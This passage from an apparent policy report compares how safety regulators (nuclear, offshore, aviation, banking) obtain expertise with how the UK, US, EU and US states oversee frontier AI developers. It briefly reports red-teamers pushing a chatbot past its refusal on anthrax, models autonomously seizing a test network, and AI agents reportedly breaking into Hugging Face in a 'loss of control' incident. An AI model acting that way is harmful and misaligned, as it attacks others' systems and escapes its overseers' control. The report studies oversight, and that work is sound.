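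Lucca and colleagues thought this fitted a theory they called "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn its rules and later sell that knowledge to banks. This would give officials a reason to make the rules more complicated than necessary. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence for the theory is loose. A crackdown makes banks want more people who understand the rules, so a rise in departures does not show that those who left had been strict. Figures for whole states and agencies could also hide individual favours. The paper cites Cohen's 1986 study of US communications commissioners, which found that those who later worked in the industry voted more favourably to it in their final year in office.

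The CVs are better evidence of how long staff stay. About 88% of people who began working for a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who began in 2008. Assuming a constant rate of departure within each group, annual losses rose from about 4% to 14%. Some of this change could be an artifact of the data, since people who spent only a year at a regulator in 1988 may no longer list it. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others. Departures to the private sector also rose in economic booms, when banks take on many of the risks that later cause failures.

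These findings complicate the case for banning officials from moving to the companies they oversaw. According to PBS, Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called for a lifetime ban, while Amit Seru doubted that the revolving door was the real reason regulation failed. Seru and the other researchers warned that restrictions could make it harder to attract and keep talented people (Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*). An agency that banned such moves would probably have to pay its staff more to compensate.

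The findings about the SEC's lawyers do not apply neatly to safety engineers. A lawyer's toughness shows up in court records and can impress a future employer, but nobody may notice that an engineer was lenient about a well design or a flight-control system unless there is an accident. Engineers could therefore hope for private-sector jobs, as the SEC's lawyers do, and have much less reason to be tough.

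### What was missing in each accident

An expert would have prevented one of these accidents only if they had changed the regulator's decision and the new decision had been enough to stop the accident.

The 737 MAX is the strongest case for expertise, because a specialist who challenged the four-second assumption early enough could have led Boeing to redesign MCAS and remove the fault. At Macondo, if a specialist had rejected the deep cement plug, the well would still have had bad cement at the bottom and a crew that misread the pressure test. At Texas City, an engineer could have spotted the danger only if OSHA had sent one.

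Expertise would have made less difference at Pike River, Fukushima and Silicon Valley Bank, where somebody at the regulator had already identified the danger. Those regulators needed someone with the will and the power to act on that knowledge. Expert, well-paid regulators would therefore probably have prevented some of these accidents, but the record does not show that they would have prevented most.

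The table classifies each case by the shortage that, if fixed, would most likely have changed the regulator's decision. "Main" marks that shortage, "partly" marks others that contributed, and a dash means the inquiries offer little evidence of one. "Authority" includes cases where officials wrongly believed they lacked the power to act, and "will" covers cases where an agency understood a danger and chose not to deal with it. Some of these judgements are close, especially for Piper Alpha.

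| Case | Staff | Skill | Information | Authority | Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | – | partly | – | – | main |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | partly | main | partly | – | – |
| Texas City, 2005 | main | partly | partly | – | partly |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | partly | main | partly | partly | partly |
| Pike River, 2010 | partly | partly | partly | main | partly |
| Fukushima, 2011 | partly | partly | partly | partly | main |
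| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | partly | partly | main | – | partly |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | partly | partly | – | partly | main |
| Alaska Airlines door plug, 2024 | – | – | main | – | partly |

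## Ways to make up for scarce expertise: industry fees, safety cases, resident inspectors and peer review

A government that cannot find enough engineers has options besides paying them more. It can charge companies for the cost of regulating them, require them to argue in writing that their systems are safe, station inspectors at their plants, or let experts from other companies do some of the checking. All four have a long history, but they each work well only if the regulator has some experts of its own.

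### Industry fees

Congress approves the annual budget of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and the NRC recovers nearly all of it through fees on the companies it licenses. A reactor's owner pays an annual fee, plus an hourly charge for work on its own plant, such as inspections and licence reviews. The NRC's manual for inspecting operating reactors, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), sets out how to charge for help from headquarters specialists. A specialist who helps an inspector for up to eight hours charges the time to a general account. Help that takes more than 16 hours needs a senior manager's approval, and the plant's owner pays for it directly.

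The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted something similar for oil and gas, whose regulator had long been short of money. Companies paid about $10 million a year in inspection fees, roughly 3% of the agency's budget. The commission thought fees should cover the whole budget, and that Congress could require this by law or the Interior Department could write it into drilling leases. It regarded drilling in public waters as a privilege that companies had to earn. It also expected secure funding to speed up permits, which would benefit the companies. The commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), told a House committee in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that fees already paid for essentially all the work of the federal regulators of telecommunications, nuclear power and pipelines.

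The cost would have been small. If $10 million was 3% of the budget, the whole budget was about $330 million, or about 46 cents for each barrel the Gulf now produces, at nearly 2 million barrels a day. Congress later raised the inspection fees but never made the industry pay the full cost.

Fees provide money, but a regulator needs more than money to get experts. In 2012 the offshore safety bureau had money for far more inspectors than it had managed to hire. The commission had anticipated this problem and recommended that the new safety agency also have job grades and salaries like the NRC's. A regulator with money and good staff can still fail to act, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank.

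The main objection to fees is that they make the regulator depend on the industry. An agency funded by fees may start to see companies as customers, and it loses income when a plant closes. How much this matters depends on who sets the fee. If Congress sets the budget and the law makes payment compulsory, no company can punish the regulator by refusing to pay. Companies can still lobby Congress for a smaller budget, but they can do that whether fees or taxes fund the agency.

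Hourly charges are more of a worry because each extra hour of scrutiny costs the company money and gives it a reason to complain. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), the manual for certain nuclear fuel plants, lets a plant with one resident inspector go ten working days without any inspector on site. Until June 2025 the limit was six. One stated reason for the flexibility is that it saves eight to ten hours of travel per trip, and therefore fees. This may be sensible, but the company gets the savings while the risk falls mostly on other people. A flat annual levy would give companies less reason to object to extra scrutiny, though the remaining companies would have to pay more each time a plant closed.

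### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company's system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore after Piper Alpha. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to identify the major hazards on each installation and explain how they controlled them. Specialists at the Health and Safety Executive then questioned the case and decided whether to accept it. Operators of existing platforms had to submit a case by November 1993 and could not run a platform after November 1995 unless its case had been accepted. Inspectors could then check the platform against what the operator had promised.

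A safety case saves the regulator work, because the company knows its own platform best and does the analysis at its own expense. But the regulator still needs experts, as it does under other goal-setting rules. Here, they must notice any hazard the company left out. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives its reviewers a 39-page guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022).

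The North Sea record since then is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed people on anything like the scale of Piper Alpha. But such disasters were rare before, too. Companies had been producing gas or oil in British waters for about 21 years when Piper Alpha burned, with no earlier fire like it. Suppose the new regime had made no difference and such disasters kept happening once every 21 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the next 38 years would still be

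e^(−38/21) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. Leaks of oil and gas are common enough to be a better measure, and recorded leaks have fallen a good deal since the 1990s. But Britain started its systematic database of leaks only in 1992, on Lord Cullen's recommendation, so there is no reliable figure for the years before. Other things also changed after the disaster. Companies fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and the new regulator had more specialists than the old one.

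Comparisons with the United States, which did not require safety cases, are not much clearer. Its offshore death rate was higher than Europe's, but Graham and Reilly pointed out that its reported injury rate was the lowest among its peers. They suspected that American companies were failing to report many injuries.

Researchers have not settled how well safety cases work elsewhere either. The paper *Safety Cases* still lists as open questions how, when and how far the method meets its users' needs. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the standard of practice as mixed and reports that companies do not use many of their safety cases effectively.

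The best-known failure of a safety case is a military one. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The aircraft's makers had finished its safety case the year before.

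The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official Nimrod review, published in October 2009. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the safety case for a Ministry of Defence project team, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. None of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrods' base had any part in it, and few knew it existed.

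Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that BAE handed over the Nimrod safety case and the customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session. BAE had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The summary of his Nimrod review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, accuses BAE of deliberately not disclosing how many hazards it had left open. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

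Even without a fuel-systems engineer, the customer could have discovered that the work was unfinished by asking for a list of the open hazards. Judging whether BAE had dealt properly with the other hazards would have taken expertise, and Haddon-Cave agreed with the safety researcher Tim Kelly that people with the skill to challenge a safety case are too often missing. The review concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care.

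Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen faults in military safety cases in general. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find reasons why it might not be. Auditors looked at the process and ignored the substance. Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

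Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. The review proposed renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and having the armed forces write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority, which may have been the most important. On a North Sea platform, the operator writes the safety case and a separate regulator can refuse it, whereas the Nimrod team bought its safety case from the manufacturer and also approved it. Nobody with power over the aircraft was therefore responsible for rejecting a poor safety case.

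### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who works permanently at the site. The NRC first tried this in the 1970s with two inspectors who covered four reactor sites, according to *Is It Working*, a review of the programme's early years. It assigned 20 residents in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident, it expanded the programme, and by 1981 it had residents at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In 2022 it had about 150 residents, including some at fuel plants and construction sites.

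The NRC assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. An early plan called for one resident per reactor plus another in charge of the site, so a two-reactor site would have had three. At least one resident or a qualified substitute should be on site every working day, with gaps of no more than three working days in a row.

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns. They also check whether the company has fixed the problems it has found. Under NRC rules, the plant must give them an office and the same access as its own employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

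Resident inspectors mainly reduce a regulator's shortage of information. The inspectors at Pike River did not know that miners were bypassing gas sensors. An inspector who was underground most days would probably have found out. Residents also know the plant already and can respond at once in an emergency.

Resident inspectors still see only part of what happens. The NRC's manual requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year on nights, weekends and holidays, counting all inspectors' time together. Nights and weekends total about 5,600 hours a year, so the minimum covers less than 1% of them. Inspectors therefore have to vary when they visit so that night crews cannot predict it.

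Working beside the same people for years also carries a risk of capture. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant staff and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships there. Residents at fuel plants must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. In 2026 the NRC raised the limit on how long a resident can stay at one plant from seven years to ten.

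The longer limit may be less dangerous than it seems, because many residents used to leave long before reaching it. The NRC (1997) reported that in November 1997 residents had been at their current site for an average of only 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in April 1994. Moving residents on prevents familiarity but also loses what they have learned about the plant. When they leave after two or three years, that loss is probably the bigger problem.

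The NRC says most residents have a degree in engineering or science, and some served in the nuclear navy. They must pass an examination before a board of at least three people and take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years. Two people cannot be experts in everything at a nuclear plant. Under the fuel plant manual, residents are to work as generalists and leave subjects such as preventing accidental chain reactions to visiting specialists.

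A resident inspector at a reactor can put a quick question directly to a specialist in the regional office or at headquarters. If the answer will take more than a few hours, the specialist needs a manager's permission. For help throughout an inspection, the regional manager has to ask the specialist's manager, and if the help will take more than 16 hours, both division directors must agree. A separate formal procedure covers disputes with the company that nobody can settle otherwise. The two mines inspectors at New Zealand's Department of Labour had almost nobody to call. But access to specialists helps only if the resident inspector realises there is something to ask about.

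In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that boric acid from the cooling water had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while the NRC had resident inspectors on site. The inspectors knew about some of the acid deposits but did not understand how serious they were.

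Inspectors also have successes, though these get less news coverage. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. It is hard to say how many accidents this has prevented, partly because every US plant has resident inspectors, so there are no plants without them to compare.

### Peer review

After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Graham and Reilly argued that the companies acted out of self-interest, because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the whole industry. Peer review also makes good use of scarce experts, because it borrows them from companies that already pay them well.

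About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. The companies' mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums, so companies pay more to insure poorly rated plants. Executives may find higher premiums and embarrassment in front of their peers harder to ignore than an engineer's criticism.

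US reactors have become more reliable since 1979, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but companies also had more experience, tighter rules and a strong financial reason to keep plants running. INPO has also missed serious problems, including those at Davis-Besse, a member plant.

Peer reviewers can identify a badly run plant without being able to change it. In the 1980s the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's managers, and the top executives left in 1988. INPO had the technical knowledge, but the company seems to have taken its criticism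 seriously only after the regulator closed the plant.

A regulator also needs to know how much weight to give a peer review. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of senior staff from different countries to review plants that invite them. To encourage US companies to take part, the NRC makes a one-time cut to some of its own inspections at a plant that has had such a review. It cuts seven kinds of inspection by 25% and three by 50%, including the one that checks how well a company finds and fixes its own problems.

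The NRC does not sit in on the review team's discussions with the company. If the team has nothing to report on a subject, it usually leaves that part of its report blank, and the NRC may accept the company's word that the team looked at it. A blank page could mean good performance or a cursory review. But the NRC independently inspects any significant safety problem the team finds, which limits the risk of relying on outsiders.

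After Deepwater Horizon, the National Commission wanted the offshore drilling industry to have a safety institute like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The institute's auditors would examine each company's safety culture, and companies would report their scores to their boards and insurers. After five years, an outsider would check whether the institute had made any difference. If it had, the regulator might require companies to join before they could drill. The commission's co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly, insisted that the American Petroleum Institute should not run the new institute, because the API lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing safety rules.

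The offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, as part of the American Petroleum Institute. The centre collects data on incidents, shares lessons and approves the firms that audit companies' safety management systems. But it does not rate each company and show the results to the others, as INPO does, and it has no mutual insurer to charge the worst ones more. INPO was also easier to start, because most nuclear companies in 1979 were local monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas oil companies compete for leases and guard their methods. The commission meant peer review to supplement government inspection, but both have turned out weaker offshore than it wanted.

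### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 and 2026

It is easiest to strengthen a regulator just after an accident. Keeping it strong is harder when nothing has gone wrong for a long time and its costs are more visible than its benefits, as is now the case for the NRC.

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reorganise, cut staff in some areas, and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order called for enforcing its deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect, so the agency may lose money if a review takes too long. Here the government is using fees to put pressure on the regulator, whereas the usual worry is that industry will. A deadline does no harm if the application is simple or the NRC has plenty of specialists, but for an unfamiliar design it could lead reviewers to stop asking questions too early.

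The following month the president removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Fixed terms are supposed to let commissioners make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. Commissioners who have seen a colleague dismissed may be more careful about disagreeing with the White House.

The executive order also told the NRC to make its oversight of existing reactors less burdensome. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes to that oversight. Together with other changes made in 2025 or planned for security, these will cut routine inspection hours by about 38%. The NRC (2026) says it will keep at least two residents at every plant. It has also changed how it assesses minor problems, so inspectors will report fewer of the least serious kind.

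The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts on the grounds that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the inspection procedures the NRC is dropping had found few problems. These arguments are reasonable, because a regulator with few experts should not assign them to inspections that achieve nothing.

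But 25 years without a meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. With roughly 100 reactors, that is about 2,500 reactor-years, which at the usual 95% confidence level can't rule out a risk as high as 3 in 2,500 per reactor per year. At that rate, today's fleet of about 95 would have a meltdown roughly every nine years. The true risk is probably far lower, and the NRC gets better evidence from more frequent events, such as unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures. Some of its evidence comes from inspections, though, and there will now be fewer of those to show whether performance is getting worse.

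A low number of findings also doesn't prove that an inspection is useless, since companies may take more care when they expect one. The NRC could have dropped the inspections at half the plants first and compared the results. The comparison would have taken a few years, but the average US plant is about 42 years old, according to CNN, and old equipment can develop problems that past performance did not reveal.

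The cuts also change who inspects the plants. The NRC expects the residents' work to make regional teams' inspections smaller and less frequent, and Morgan Lewis reports that residents will help with engineering inspections. Residents know their plants well, but they are mostly generalists. If specialists visit less often, a resident who misreads a sign of trouble, as happened at Davis-Besse, may be less likely to have a colleague there to correct the mistake.

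The NRC is reducing its role in security too. It currently leads the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, but by 2028 the plant's owner will lead them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC has also overhauled the programme through which its staff can formally disagree with a decision, as Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reported. That programme matters more when political pressure is strong, because a specialist who objects to a decision may have few other ways to be heard.

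None of this means US reactors have become unsafe. The NRC still has inspectors at every plant, far more technical staff than most safety regulators, and the power to shut a reactor down. INPO also continues its reviews and may catch some problems that NRC inspectors no longer look for. But if companies come to doubt that the NRC would close a badly run plant, they will have less reason to listen to INPO.

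## Staff, pay and access at the bodies that oversee AI developers

No government has yet combined expert staff, on-site inspectors and the power to order a shutdown for AI, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. Britain has a strong public team of testers, but the team needs companies' agreement to test their models. The European Union can demand access to models and fine their developers, but it has only a few dozen people for this work. In the United States, a small federal centre tests models, other agencies review some of them before release under unpublished rules, and a few states have passed reporting laws. Two developers have let private evaluators into their offices, largely on the developers' own terms.

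### Testers and enforcers

Specialists test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. They might ask it to break into a practice computer network, or try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. They need the company to give them access to the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off. Officials who enforce a law need the power to demand information and punish violations, and enough knowledge to notice when a company's answer is wrong.

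| Body | Power over companies | Staff | Budget | Pay for specialists | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | none | over 100 technical staff | about $80 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 (2025) | by agreement |
| US centre (CAISSI) | none | a small team with no permanent director | $10 million to $15 million a year | federal scales, up to just under $200,000 | by agreement |
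| EU AI Office | can demand information and access, order changes and fine | 145 in all, about 35 on enforcement | part of the European Commission's | EU staff scales | compulsory since August 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois | can sue and fine | part of larger state departments | part of those departments' | state scales | company reports, plus audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The staff figures count different things. Britain's covers technical people, while the EU's total includes lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI.

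### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute says its structure lets it "operate like a startup" inside government, and its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to an algorithm of their own.

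The institute's publications are the best evidence of its ability. Its December 2025 report found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they previously could not do, according to the encyclopaedia entry *AI Security Institute*. A year later, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded at the task.

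The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute disclosed that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute could tell the public that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

Few of the regulators in the accident inquiries could have run tests like these. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) read BP's description of a well, and the FAA read Boeing's description of MCAS. The institute ran the product itself, so it did not have to rely on the company's account of what the product could do. A public body can evidently build that ability within a few years.

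But the institute tests only what companies agree to show it. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, make a company switch off the safeguards, or delay a release because of a bad result. Like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, it can criticise but cannot order a shutdown, and no British regulator can order one for an AI model.

### The US centre

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

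The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* puts the centre's budget at $11 million and requests $28 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP, a think tank, gives an operating budget of $15 million and calls it too small for the centre's tasks. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computers.

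There is some support for spending more. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre.

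Leadership has been a bigger problem than money this year. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political appointees will soften or withhold findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

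The centre has also stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November. Earlier, in June, a senator had asked two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. But the centre's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came later or did not cover that model. Without published research, people outside the government will struggle to judge how good the centre's testers are. The British institute publishes reports, so other researchers can criticise its methods.

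The centre's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Promoting American AI abroad gives it a reason to be lenient with American models, although nothing public shows that it has been. MMS had a similar conflict of interest when it both sold drilling leases and oversaw safety.

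### The unpublished US framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

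The government has not released the framework. According to Conner, outsiders do not know, among other things, which models it covers, who has been able to read it, or whether a company that follows it may also share a model with foreign governments. The British institute would lose much of its value if the framework stopped American companies from giving it unreleased models.

A nonprofit ethics group sued on 1 September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. This secrecy also hides any expertise gap. After the Macondo blowout, investigators could read the permit file and question the official who had approved BP's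 deep cement plug. Nobody outside the government can say who reviewed the Anthropic models in June or what those reviewers understood about the models.

The government also has a voluntary agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) reports that their chief executives met Trump on 29 September. Under the accord, they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press says the administration has not explained how it will check that they do. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute complains that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that no threshold defines a failure. The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but a supporter of strict oversight could make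 the same complaint, since inspectors need a standard to inspect against. The article also quotes a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, as threatening more export controls against any company that does not "cooperate".

### The EU AI Office

According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 and gave it the job of enforcing the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Its full powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can require documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to fix a model, restrict it or take it off the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

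Before August, the EU depended on developers to offer access to their models. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about cyberattacks in the spring, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen added that access to models would become compulsory "where necessary".

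The office now has 145 people in six teams, a Commission official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Touzet, an advocate of early enforcement, told the same outlet that only about 35 of them work on enforcement, and wanted them to concentrate on the companies with the most capable models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the group Pour Demain called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be more than four times the current enforcement staff.

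Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is hiring. The Commission has also brought in a scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who researches how to verify and control AI systems (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The office therefore has some expertise, but its position still resembles OSHA's before the Texas City explosion, with demanding rules and very few people who can apply them. However, OSHA had thousands of plants to cover, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If the office divided all 35 people among seven companies, it would have five people for each.

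### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. State lawmakers had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 states by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Laws in three states apply most directly to frontier AI developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and the attorney general enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million,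 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state is creating an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining banks and insurers but is new to AI.

A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits mean the state doesn't have to hire its own testers, but its staff will still have to recognise when an audit has checked only the paperwork, as some audits of railway safety cases did.

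These laws mainly address gaps in information. A state doesn't need to know much about how a model works to fine a company for failing to report an incident. The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%.

States can also sue, which lets them force a company to produce documents and make its employees testify under oath. Neither the British institute nor the US centre can do this. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Bonta called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits usually come after the harm and take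 years.

### Public salaries and company salaries

In 2025 the British institute advertised pay of £65,000 to £145,000 a year for most technical staff. This combined an ordinary civil-service salary with a technical allowance, which was the larger part at the top of the range. The government also made pension contributions worth about 29% of the basic salary, excluding the allowance. The allowance serves the same purpose as the special salary rates for US petroleum engineers, but is far more generous for senior staff.

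In its job notices that year, OpenAI typically offered safety researchers in San Francisco between $250,000 and $450,000, plus equity. The British range converts to about $86,000 to $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, so OpenAI's salaries were two to three times as high for similar research. San Francisco's higher cost of living narrows the gap with London, but equity widens it, because the institute has none to offer and shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

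The pay gap is similar in the US, where ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000. A researcher earning a salary of $450,000 would lose more than half of it by joining the government, and would stop receiving company shares.

These pay gaps are about as wide as the one between the Bureau of Land Management and oil companies in North Dakota. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute has hired over 100 technical people. It can offer them work on models from several rival companies and, according to its *Expression of Interest*, "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. Its hiring suggests that a public body can recruit technical staff without matching company pay if the work is unusual and the pay is tolerable. The hiring total does not show whom the institute failed to attract, or how long its recruits will stay.

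Most of the known moves are from companies into government. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Recruits from companies know where a developer might have cut corners. They may also have friends at their former employer, and those who were paid partly in shares may still own shares in a company whose models they test.

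The US centre was also looking for AI experts in March 2026, according to *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). The government fired the centre's first director the following month, and nothing suggests that a company had outbid it. A higher salary would do little to reassure a candidate who had seen that happen.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between how well evaluators and the company understand its systems. The company says evaluators should have expertise and should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.

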